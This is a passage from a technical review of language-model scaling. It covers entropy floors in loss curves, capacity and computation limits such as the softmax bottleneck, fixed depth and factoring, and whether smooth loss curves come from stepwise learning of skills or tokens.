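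They also looked for long-range structure without using a model, and found that characters thousands of positions apart in web text still share a little information, so at least some of the long-range dependence is real. But the code length fell much more slowly than shorter contexts would suggest. That doesn't refute Hilberg, because a code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, which may fall faster than the models' losses.

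*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the range more than tenfold. The researchers took 500 old books and 500 long scientific documents, each up to 131,008 tokens, and had four base models score the same 32 tokens repeatedly, each time with more of the preceding text. The code length fell through twelve doublings of the context without levelling off. Each doubling reduced it by less than the one before, and the reductions followed a power law with an exponent between 0.27 and 0.38. Code repositories and formal proofs did not follow a single power law.

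Lufkin and colleagues call this pattern self-similar, because stretching all the distances by some factor only rescales the savings. It corresponds to a code length of the form

h(C) = h∞ + K/C^η

where C is the length of the context, K and η are constants, and h∞ is the entropy rate. They worked with differences between code lengths because h∞ is unknown and cancels out. Their results are therefore just as compatible with Hilberg's zero as with a positive rate. The formula has the same structure as a scaling law with a floor, and an extrapolation to infinite context would have the same trouble separating the entropy from what the models miss.

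As context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the models' uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token. If the power law continued forever, unlimited context would save only another 0.1 to 0.2 bits. So if the entropy rate of these texts is zero, most of the remaining code length must come from flaws in the models.

### Agreement is weak evidence

Three of the four models in the study by Scheibner and colleagues had almost the same code length beyond 1,000 characters of context. This agreement doesn't show that they have found the entropy, because all four are transformers that learned from large amounts of web text by minimising the same loss. In the rule world, all such networks would agree perfectly because they would all miss the same pattern.

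The same models disagreed considerably below 100 characters of context, where prediction depends largely on spelling and grammar. If they all matched the true distribution at every length, they would agree there too. Scheibner and colleagues point out that training averages the loss over strings of thousands of tokens, so positions with little context contribute very little to it.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the excess loss of similar models into two parts. One part comes from the models' disagreements, and averaging their predictions removes it. The models share the other part, so averaging can't remove it and comparing the models can't reveal it. Calculating the shared part requires assuming a floor, and for web text from August 2026 the paper allows for anything from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte. At 4.5 bytes per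 token, this range is about 0.3 nats per token wide, more than three times the difference between the coin world and the rule world.

A model's code length can also be compared with its own entropy, meaning the loss it would have if its probabilities were true. The two matched closely at long contexts for three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested. In the study by Lufkin and colleagues, the code length exceeded the models' entropy by at most 4% at any context length. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show why a poor model can match as well as a nearly perfect one. A model is calibrated if, whenever it gives a certain set of probabilities, the next tokens occur with those frequencies. Its average loss then equals its average entropy. For example, a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus is perfectly calibrated. The even split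 in the rule world is calibrated as well, since each candidate turns up half the time.

### What moves the floor

Even a perfect model's loss floor would depend on the test conditions, including context length. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) shows that the training loss is an average over every position in the model's context window, and that the loss at each position can't fall below the entropy given the tokens before it. The paper assumes that this entropy falls as a power of the number of earlier tokens, so a longer window lowers the floor. Whether the loss from missing context counts as entropy is partly a matter of definition. If the last chapter of a novel depends on a scene 50,000 words earlier, a model with a 2,000-token window can't use that scene. The resulting loss is entropy if the true distribution is conditional on the window,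 and part of the limiting gap if it is conditional on the whole book.

The floor is measured per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. On the web text that Scheibner and colleagues used, one tokenizer averaged 4.65 characters per token and another 4.79. At an entropy of 0.5 bits per character, the second gives a floor 0.05 nats per token higher for the same text. Comparisons between models are safer in bits per character or per byte.

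The mixture of texts has a larger effect. Zhong and colleagues found lower entropy rates for children's stories than for general fiction, and the highest for modern poetry. Code has an even lower entropy rate. If the floor were 1.69 nats for prose and 0.22 for code, raising the share of code by five percentage points would lower the average by 0.07 nats. The floor also rises if the test text comes from a different source than the training text. Luo and colleagues trained on public code and tested on a company's internal code, so even a perfect model of the public code would have had some predictive gap on the test.

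Duplicated text can push the loss below the entropy of the writing process. If a test passage also appears in the training data, a model can reproduce it from memory, however unpredictable it was when written. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore used web pages newer than most of their models, and Scheibner and colleagues included dated news articles for the same reason. Licence notices and other boilerplate also repeat, but they recur in new documents too, so their low entropy is part of the true distribution.

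### Which distribution is the true one?

Taken literally, the distribution of a finite corpus is a random draw from its documents. C4, the web collection that Scheibner and colleagues used, has about 365 million documents, so picking one at random involves 19.7 nats of uncertainty, or about 12 tokens' worth at 1.69 nats per token. Once a reader has seen enough to identify the document, the rest is certain. For documents of 1,000 tokens, the entropy would be 0.02 nats per token, and a model that reached it would have memorised the collection.

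"The true distribution" usually means the process that produced the corpus and could have produced other documents. This doesn't specify whether those other documents would have the same authors or different ones, or whether they would describe the same events or others that never happened. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) asks whether the probabilities should describe one register of a particular language or any register of any language. *Excess entropy in natural language* concludes that identifying a correct probability measure for texts seems impossible. It suggests measuring the complexity of individual texts instead, based on the shortest program that could print each one.

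Nobody can rerun the process that produced a text to see how often each possible next token would follow. A passage of several hundred words usually occurs only once, so researchers have only one continuation from which to estimate the probabilities of the next token. They could ask a thousand people to continue the passage, but this would show how those people write, and most of them would know less than the author about what comes next.

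## What parts of the true distribution are beyond a network of limited size and computation?

In the rule world, the text contains a pattern that no network in the family can detect. Several known limits on neural networks could have much the same effect. Some weaken quickly as networks grow, but others weaken so slowly that their effect would look like a permanent floor in the loss.

### The closest fit in a limited family

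With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training selects the network in the family whose probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones. If no network in the family matches the true distribution, the selected network only approximates it and may well rely on a heuristic.

Suppose a family of models can use only the number, singular or plural, of the noun nearest to the verb. The subject always settles the choice between "is" and "are", and the nearest noun has the same number as the subject in nine sentences out of ten. The best model in the family gives a probability of 0.9 to the form that matches the nearest noun. Its average loss at the verb is 0.33 nats, although the entropy of the true distribution there is zero. A model that gave the matching form a probability of 0.99 would have a higher loss, 0.47 nats. After "The keys to the cabinet", the best model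 gives "is" a probability of 0.9 even though "are" is correct, and further training will not fix this error.

More generally, if the models in a family can use only a summary of the context, the best of them assigns each token a probability equal to how often it follows that summary. The gap is the information about the next token that is in the full context but not in the summary. The nearest-noun rule increases loss, as premise 4 of the scaling argument requires, but every other model in its family has a higher loss.

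More text can't close this gap. Jeon and Van Roy proved a bound for data from an infinitely wide network. One term in the bound, which they call the misspecification error, accounts for the learning network's limited width and is the same for any amount of data.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the exact rule is simple but takes many steps to run. They used an elementary cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders form, travel along the row and collide. They trained transformers to predict the row many steps later. Some predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the rows in between.

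At low compute, the direct models did better than the step-by-step models, probably because the latter couldn't work through all the steps. With more compute, the direct models improved, and an estimate of how much structure they had learned rose. Finzi and colleagues interpret this as the models recognising more kinds of glider and collision. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the rule itself. Until then, extra compute had made the shortcuts more elaborate instead of replacing them with the rule. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the information in the models but did not trace their mechanisms. They also think such a sudden switch is uncommon with natural data.

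### Long texts and finite models

Predictive information is the information that the past of a sequence contains about its future. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby compared three simulated sequences of a billion binary digits each. In the first, a fixed rule linked neighbouring digits, so looking further back than the last digit didn't help predict the next one. In the second, the strength of the link changed every 400,000 digits. A longer stretch gave a better estimate of the current strength, and the predictive information grew as the logarithm of the stretch's length. In the third, links between distant digits changed as well. Longer stretches kept revealing weaker links, and the predictive information grew as a power of the length.

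If a source has K unknown parameters, N symbols of its output carry about (K/2) log₂ N bits of predictive information. A power of N eventually exceeds this for any K, so no source with a finite number of parameters can sustain power-law growth in predictive information forever. Bialek and colleagues mention hints that predictive information in language grows as a power law. Lufkin and colleagues' measurements on long documents also suggest this, with exponents of roughly 0.62 to 0.73.

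If the predictive information were exactly N^0.65 bits, it would overtake that of a source with a thousand parameters only after about 1.5 million symbols. For a source with a million parameters, it would take about 150 billion symbols, which is longer than any single document.

A reader must also infer the parameters in this argument from the text at hand, whereas a language model's weights are fixed before it reads anything. For a trained transformer, the context window's length is the tighter limit. This limit loosens as windows grow, and if the trend found by Lufkin and colleagues continues, text more than 100 kilobytes back adds little.

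### The width of the output layer

A transformer represents each context as a vector of d numbers, where d is the network's width. The output layer stores another vector of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. A table of the log probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token, has rank at most d + 1, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 or fewer rows.

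Suppose d is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose vectors have the same length and point north, east, south and west. The scores of the north and south tokens always add up to zero, as do those of the east and west tokens, so the probabilities of north and south have the same product as those of east and west. In a context where north and south each follow half the time and the others never do, the model's best prediction is a quarter for each token, which leaves a gap of 0.69 nats. Rearranging the vectors only moves the problem to another pair of tokens, but adding a third dimension removes it.

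Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck. As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates their theorem, if d is less than the rank of the true table minus one, the model's probabilities are wrong in at least one context, whatever the rest of the network does. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a width of 2 is enough to match the most likely token's correct probability to any desired precision. In the compass example, any one token can have a probability close to one. The bottleneck distorts how a model divides probability among several candidates, so in principle it can raise the loss without making any top guess wrong.

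Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, trained output layers of restricted rank on top of frozen language models. Performance worsened noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. The rank bottleneck may also explain why models in the public Pythia series with 410 million parameters or fewer got worse late in training.

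Godey and colleagues estimated the rank of text itself by counting which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens. Approximating the table of counts with one of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, which became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000. Chinchilla has a width of 8,192, so its output layer probably can't match the true distribution exactly. But the loss rose slowly with the approximation error in these experiments, which suggests that the increase in loss at this width is small. The increase disappears once the width is about as large as the vocabulary.

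### A fixed number of layers

A transformer processes all positions in a text at the same time, one layer after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the last, before it gives its probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a story describes a performer who hides a coin under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups many times and then lifts the cup with the coin. The swaps determine which cup that is, so the answer has zero entropy. Following the coin swap by swap takes as many sequential steps as there are swaps. A network can use fewer steps by combining neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combining those rearrangements in the same way until one remains. A thousand swaps need only ten such rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds one round. A network with a fixed number of layers still fails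 beyond some number of swaps, but adding a few layers greatly increases the number it can handle.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that constant-depth circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass if the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that such circuits can't track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. They also believe that some calculations have no shortcut like combining swaps in pairs, so the number of layers needed would grow much faster with the length of the calculation.

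Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the story gives the coin's position after every swap, each new position depends only on the previous position and the latest swap. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, for the result that enough intermediate steps let transformers compute more than they can in a single pass. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

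But a model can't write out intermediate steps when its pretraining loss is measured. The loss scores its prediction of each next token in existing text, and writers often leave out their working. An answer key, for example, may list only final results. A model may therefore have a large gap on the answer's tokens even though it would get the answer right if it could write out the steps first.

### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

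More layers help little if the calculation is too long. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) constructed sequences that are easy to check but hard to predict symbol by symbol. Their construction resembles a text that gives a logical formula, followed by a list of true and false values that satisfy it. Checking a list is quick, but to predict its first value, a model must find out which satisfying lists begin with "true" and which with "false". A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible lists, and every known method needs a search of this kind for some formulas.

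The probability of a next symbol is the total probability of all continuations that begin with it, divided by the total for all continuations. For the sequences that Lin and colleagues constructed, even approximating this ratio is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of parameters needed grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. This holds even if training uses unlimited data and computation, because the result concerns what a model with the best possible parameters can represent.

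For texts of limited length, computational hardness doesn't strictly imply that the gap levels off above zero as networks grow. A large enough network could, like a lookup table, store the right probabilities for every possible beginning of a text. But the table grows exponentially with text length, so no developer could build a network large enough to close the gap this way.

Ordinary writing can create similar problems, because authors often choose an ending first or discard drafts that don't fit. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers filtering an efficient language model's outputs with an efficient yes-or-no test. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then in some cases no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the texts that pass. According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026), rhyme, metre and fixed endings pose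 this kind of problem. It can be solved exactly if each word depends only on the one before it, but with longer dependence the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of logical formulas. Neither result shows that English sonnets are hard to predict in practice.

Finzi and colleagues discuss Sutskever's example of a murder mystery whose last page names the culprit. The author can choose the culprit first and plant clues afterwards. A model that predicts the name must infer it from the clues, which the author never had to do. Learning the true distribution well enough to make the best predictions can therefore require a method that played no part in writing the text.

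### One factor of a large number

Suppose a text contains the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, a 2,048-bit number, followed by the smaller prime. The product determines the prime, so the prime's conditional entropy is zero. But nobody has published a method that factors such numbers in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. A predictor that can't factor the product can infer little about the prime from it, so its total loss on the prime's digits is about 1,000 bits, or 693 nats.

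A predictor could halve that loss by using a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which efficiently recovers a prime factor from the product and the first half of the factor's bits. The predictor would still lose about 500 bits on the first half but could then calculate the rest. A transformer probably couldn't run the method between two tokens, because it takes many sequential steps.

Finzi and colleagues note that the order of the numbers also matters. If the text gives both primes first, a predictor's total loss is about 2,000 bits, because it can multiply the primes to get the product. If the product comes first, the total is about 3,000 bits for a predictor that can't factor. The entropy of the text is the same in both cases. The researchers measured a similar asymmetry with rule 30, a cellular automaton that produces chaotic patterns. Transformers that predicted the row eight steps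 later reached a loss equal to the entropy, but those that predicted the original row from the later one stayed above it.

Majumdar defines a ceiling on reliability as the share of the output's uncertainty that the input can resolve. For the factoring text, this share is 100%, so perfect reliability is possible in principle. The ceiling depends only on information, not on the computation needed to use it.

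Such texts would barely raise the average loss. If one appeared every billion tokens, it would add 0.0000007 nats per token, compared with Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25 nats. To add 0.01 nats, one would have to appear about every 69,000 tokens, or some 20 million times in Chinchilla's training data.

Checksums are a more common example. A checksum is a short code that programs compute from a file to detect changes in it. An ordinary program can calculate it quickly, but the calculation involves a long chain of steps, so a network with too few layers can only guess the result. Guessing a 256-bit checksum would add 177 nats to the total loss, and one would have to appear about every 18,000 tokens to add 0.01 nats to the average loss per token.

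### Entropy for a limited compute budget

If the true distribution takes too much computation to calculate, a bounded learner needs a different target. Finzi and colleagues define one for a fixed number of steps T. They consider every program that can both calculate the probability of a text and generate texts within T steps, and choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected loss on the data, both in bits. The expected loss of that program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. The length of that program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract.

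A model's loss then splits into three parts instead of two:

loss = H + (H_T − H) + (loss − H_T)

H is the ordinary entropy. The second part is the extra loss due to limited computation, and the third is roughly the loss that better training within the same budget could remove. This is approximate because the definition also penalises long programs, and a longer one might achieve a slightly lower loss. Training a neural network may also never find the best program. If this split describes language models, the fitted floor may be closer to H_T than to H, and the usual practice of treating the floor as entropy alone would wrongly count the loss due to limited computation as entropy.

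The second part can be huge. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from random digits. If it expands 256 bits into a million, the entropy of the sequence is 256 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million for any polynomial budget. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

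In other cases, the lowest loss a network can reach falls as its compute budget grows. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid h of the starting cells and trained transformers to predict the final row from the rest. The loss eventually reached the true entropy of h bits, but the compute this took grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the networks were testing all 2^h possible values of the hidden cells. When the rule ran for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, the loss did not fall, even though the transformers received the complete starting row.

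### How far scaling can push the limits back

Developers usually make networks deeper and wider together, and often lengthen the context window. With the coefficients printed in 2022, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss takes 91 times the compute and 7.7 times the parameters. If depth and width grew by the same factor, each would roughly double. Doubling the width to about 16,000 would take it past the 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions at which Godey and colleagues found the approximation error negligible. Twice as many layers would allow twice as many rounds of combining swaps, enough to follow the coin through a million swaps instead of a thousand. But if every hidden cell in the rule 30 experiment doubles the compute required, 91 times the compute would be enough for only six or seven more cells, and it would make practically no difference to finding a factor of a 2,048-bit number.

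One possible reply is that the limits that barely change concern unusual texts. Hardness proofs describe a problem's worst cases as its size grows without limit, while most sentences are short and their writers had little time to calculate. Most formulas and puzzles in ordinary text are small enough for a reader to solve. On this view, a large transformer could come very close to the true distribution of everyday prose even if it never learned to factor.

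This is plausible for most tokens, but nobody has measured how much of the loss on real text comes from calculations the models can't perform. Mysteries and answer keys show that text can be hard to predict even when writing it took limited effort. Programs also produce part of any web corpus, including checksums and encrypted data. Where the hidden rule is as good as a secure pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can distinguish the coin world from the rule world, so a larger model's loss would not reveal the difference.

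## Why is the loss curve smooth if models learn in steps, and does smoothness tell us what is learned?

The average loss over millions of tokens can fall smoothly even if the model learns each pattern abruptly, because it learns different patterns at different times. The curve's shape may then depend mainly on how common the patterns are, and it can be the same whether the model learns rules, heuristics or memorised strings.

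### From discrete units to a power law

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models learn in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. The paper assumes that models learn the most frequently used quanta first and that the frequencies of use follow a power law.

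In the simplest version, predicting each token depends on a single unit. The share of tokens that depend on the kth most common unit, p_k, is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant. Suppose each unit lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, Δ. A model that has learned the n most common units still has this much loss to remove:

Δ × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ constant × n^−a

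The right side follows because the sum is close to the integral of x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a/a.

If a is 1, the most common unit accounts for 61% of tokens, the next for 15% and the one after that for 7%. Suppose that learning a unit lowers the loss on each of its tokens by 2 nats. A model that has learned the 10 most common units then has 0.116 nats left to remove, and one that has learned the first 100 has 0.012. The eleventh unit lowers the loss by 0.01 nats, about 9% of what remained, and the hundred-and-first lowers it by 0.00012 nats, about 1%. In general, after n units, the next one removes about a/n of the remaining removable loss, so after a few thousand units the steps would be too small to see on a plot.

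To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume every unit takes up the same number of parameters. The number of units learned is then proportional to the number of parameters N, and the remaining loss falls as N^−a. For data, they assume a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a unit. A corpus of D tokens contains D × p_n examples of unit n, so the number of units learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)) and the remaining loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). With a equal to 1, a model trained on a hundred times as much text learns ten times as many units, and its remaining loss falls to a tenth.

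The theory thus predicts the data exponent from the parameter exponent. The 2022 Chinchilla coefficients have a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value is 0.28. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a data exponent of 0.37, while the theory would predict 0.26. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict their model.

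They also built a dataset that satisfies the assumptions by mixing 500 small tasks whose frequencies follow a power law with a equal to 0.4. In each task, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. When they trained small networks on this dataset, the loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the average over tasks followed a power law. The exponents matched the theory only roughly. Over training, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, and the networks learned rare tasks sooner than the theory assumes.

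*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests why the frequencies might follow a power law. It uses percolation theory, which describes the clusters that form when random links join neighbouring points. At a critical link probability, the cluster sizes follow a power law. If each cluster of similar data requires its own function, the clusters behave like the units of Michaud and colleagues.

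### A lookup table with the same curve

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same data exponent for a learner that has no skills. The learner sees a series of items, such as words, each with a fixed label. It stores every item with its label in a table. When an item recurs, the learner recalls the label, and when an item is new, it has no answer, which counts as an error. The expected error after n examples is the probability that the next item is new:

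Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

If the kth item's frequency is proportional to k^−(a+1), the error after n examples falls approximately as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a equal to 1, the table has no answer for about 7% of items after 100 examples and 0.7% after 10,000. With a equal to 0.1, the exponent is 1/11, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many examples. Both curves become straight lines on logarithmic axes, like those of Kaplan and colleagues.

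The table never generalises or replaces one way of predicting with another. Entries don't change once stored, and the error falls only because new items become rarer. This makes the table the main counterexample to step 5 of the scaling argument, in which a steadily falling loss means that the true mechanism is replacing heuristics. The table is consistent with the weaker reading, because its answers do get closer to the truth on average. Hutter also analysed a version with noisy labels, where the learner must combine past labels instead of recalling one. Its loss stops falling at a value set by the label noise, so even a loss floor doesn't distinguish this learner from one that has found a rule.

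The shape of the curve depends on the data. If ten items are equally common, the same table's error falls exponentially and is below 1% after 50 examples. If the items' frequencies decline exponentially, the error falls as 1/n. Hutter also tried the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words in that excerpt occur only once. The error roughly followed a power law at first, then fell faster because the text contains a finite number of words.

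Hutter calls his lookup table "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but believes that it captures a true reason for power laws in data size. Language models can predict passages that never occurred in their training data, which no table of whole passages could do. Gwern's argument about the space needed to store worked additions also suggests that language models aren't lookup tables. Hutter's table has unlimited space, but limiting that space doesn't remove the power law. *Scaling laws for associative memories* (2024) derives scaling laws in both capacity and data for a memory of finite size.

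Language models' performance on new text and the amount of storage memorisation would take are good reasons to think that the models do more than memorise. The smoothness of the loss curve is not further evidence for this.

### Steps in the loss of single tokens

To find out whether real language models learn in steps, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for public Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call the first kind of token monogenic, because it would depend on a single unit, and the second kind polygenic. But we would also expect gradual improvement if there were no units. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption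 is probably that everything models learn is discrete. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because the study had only one training run at each size.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies of the units. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, meaning the change in the parameters that would most reduce the loss on each token. Tokens with similar gradients presumably rely on the same part of the network. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the models' scaling curve implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on their artificial dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. With errors this large, the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

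Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied the question on a larger scale, with more than 110 training runs. The longest trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. Another 50 runs varied the amount of data from 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 runs varied the model's size up to about 6 billion parameters, with 10 billion training tokens each. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a fixed validation text:

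loss at time t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and τ is its midpoint, the token's learning time. For the other sets of runs, t is the amount of data or the size of the model.

The average of the fitted curves was close to the measured loss. The learning times had a heavy tail and approximately followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with the same average drop, placed at that token's own learning time. The sum still closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell with training time, data and model size. According to these results, the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on when the model learns each token, and much less on the shape of each drop.

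The data seem to determine much of the order in which models learn. In three runs that differed only in their random seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at similar times. The models learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that needed a long one.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to change the curve. They continued training a small model from step 2,000 on a data mixture with more of the samples whose tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In a separate test on artificial arithmetic problems, they made all difficulty levels equally common, and the loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law.

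Some tokens remained unlearned. Their flat curves don't show whether they are unpredictable or depend on a pattern the model hasn't learned, so following single tokens doesn't distinguish the coin world from the rule world either.

### How much do the fitted curves show?

An S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers can fit many trajectories, including a slow decline if λ is small and a sudden drop if λ is large. If a token's loss falls several times, the curve still gives only one learning time. Wang and colleagues use the curve as a simple way to extract the dominant drop from noisy data and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

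Their reconstruction is also less surprising than it looks, because if a curve fits each token well, the average of the curves has to resemble the average loss. Replacing each token's own drop with a shared one is a more demanding test. But much of the evidence that the drops are alike comes from averages over groups of tokens, and those averages can be similar even if the tokens within each group differ a lot.

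Combining the tokens of even a single training sample also smooths out the steps. Wang and colleagues describe individual tokens as changing in steps, but the power laws they fitted to the losses of whole samples were useful for predicting which samples the model would soon improve on. Using these predictions to choose the training data made the loss fall about 12% faster.

In these fits, the loss follows a power law because the learning times do, so the power law in learning times also needs explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that it comes from the hierarchical structure of language. More complex patterns are more numerous, but each one is rarer. If their number grows exponentially with complexity and the frequency of each falls exponentially, the number of patterns at a given frequency follows a power law. This is plausible, but their measurements on real text don't test it.

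### Steps that a token's own loss hides

A token's loss may fall gradually because predicting the token requires several skills that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills in a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. To get the tens digit of 247 + 385, for example, the model must add 4 and 8 and carry a 1 from the units column. If it learns column addition before carrying, the loss curve for that digit combines the improvements from both skills.

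Their method, POLCA, separates the improvements by the direction in which the parameters move. We can think of a network's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and training moves that point. At each saved checkpoint, the researchers find the directions along which the slope of the loss changes most sharply. They add these to a list, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They later discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole of training.

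For each example, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along each direction. The estimate is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, multiplied by the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Adding these estimates up over training gives each example a separate loss curve for each direction. For each direction, they cluster the examples whose curves have similar shapes and timing, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill.

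Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the ordinary loss curves of single examples and found groups that corresponded to digit positions. When they clustered the separate curves, they also found groups that corresponded to carrying. They report interpretable groups in English text as well.

This shows how a gradual curve can conceal distinct skills, even for a single token. It also makes the hypothesis that models learn in steps harder to refute, because one can describe any gradual decline as a sum of small enough steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's rate of change increases most, and call it hidden if it comes after the ordinary loss has flattened. Even a very gradual curve has such a moment, so a change can meet this definition without being abrupt. The match with carrying is stronger evidence, because we can define carrying without looking at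 the model.

### What a drop can mean

Even a real and sudden drop in loss doesn't show what the model learned. Suppose a model initially gives "is" and "are" a probability of 0.5 each. It could then learn the nearest-noun heuristic, memorise one sentence, or learn to find the subject. The table gives the loss at the verb in each case, assuming the heuristic gives its preferred form a probability of 0.9 and the other two methods give theirs 0.99.

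| Loss at the verb, in nats | "The keys are" | "The keys to the cabinet are" | "The letters in the drawer are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nearest-noun heuristic | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Memorised the cabinet sentence | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Subject rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A researcher who tracks the loss only on "The keys are" sees it drop whether the model learns the heuristic or the rule. One who tracks only the cabinet sentence sees a drop whether the model memorises the sentence or learns the rule. To tell these cases apart, they would need to choose sentences on which the methods disagree, which requires already suspecting a particular heuristic.

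The average can be even more misleading. If the heuristic is right in nine sentences out of ten, as in the earlier example, acquiring it lowers the average loss at the verb from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, although the loss rises in the tenth sentence. Replacing the heuristic with the rule later lowers the average from 0.33 to 0.01. The two drops are nearly the same size, but the model gains a predictive proxy in the first and loses it in the second. Rising losses on single tokens can be a clue that a model has acquired a heuristic, but they could also mean that it has forgotten something. Wang and colleagues allowed for such rises in their fits.

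The groups that Michaud and colleagues found in real models contain a similar mixture. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, which might reflect a general procedure. Another, from a small model trained on children's stories, contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", a fixed phrase. Both count as units in their theory, and learning either lowers the loss. Michaud and colleagues point out that the groups are examples of what a model can do and don't show how it does it.

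### Power laws without units

In other theories, the same kind of curve comes from gradual improvement. Hutter reviews an old result about approximating a function of d variables by dividing the input space into a grid of cells and using one parameter to store the function's value in each. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters and, if the function has a limited slope, halves the largest possible error. That error therefore falls as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of parameters, and predictions improve a little everywhere as the grid gets finer. Sharma and Kaplan later took d to be the dimension of the data as the network represents them, which can be much smaller than the number of input variables.

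Kernel theories, which describe learning as fitting a weighted sum of fixed functions, also predict power laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* argues that these theories offer limited guidance about language models, because language models develop new features during training. The paper also cites work in which power laws arise without requiring power-law structure in the data. One example is a network that represents many features in overlapping ways, and another is models trained on random walks through graphs.

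The paper's own theory predicts the data exponent from two measured exponents, g and c. It assumes that the entropy of the next token, above its limit, falls as n^−g for a context of n tokens, and it describes the statistical link between two tokens at distance n as weakening as n^−c. Estimates of this link from a corpus of D tokens have random errors proportional to 1/√D, so the link is detectable only if n^−c is larger than about 1/√D. This limits the useful context to a length proportional to D^(1/(2c)). If a model quickly learns to use everything within that range, its loss above the limit falls as D^(−g/(2c)).

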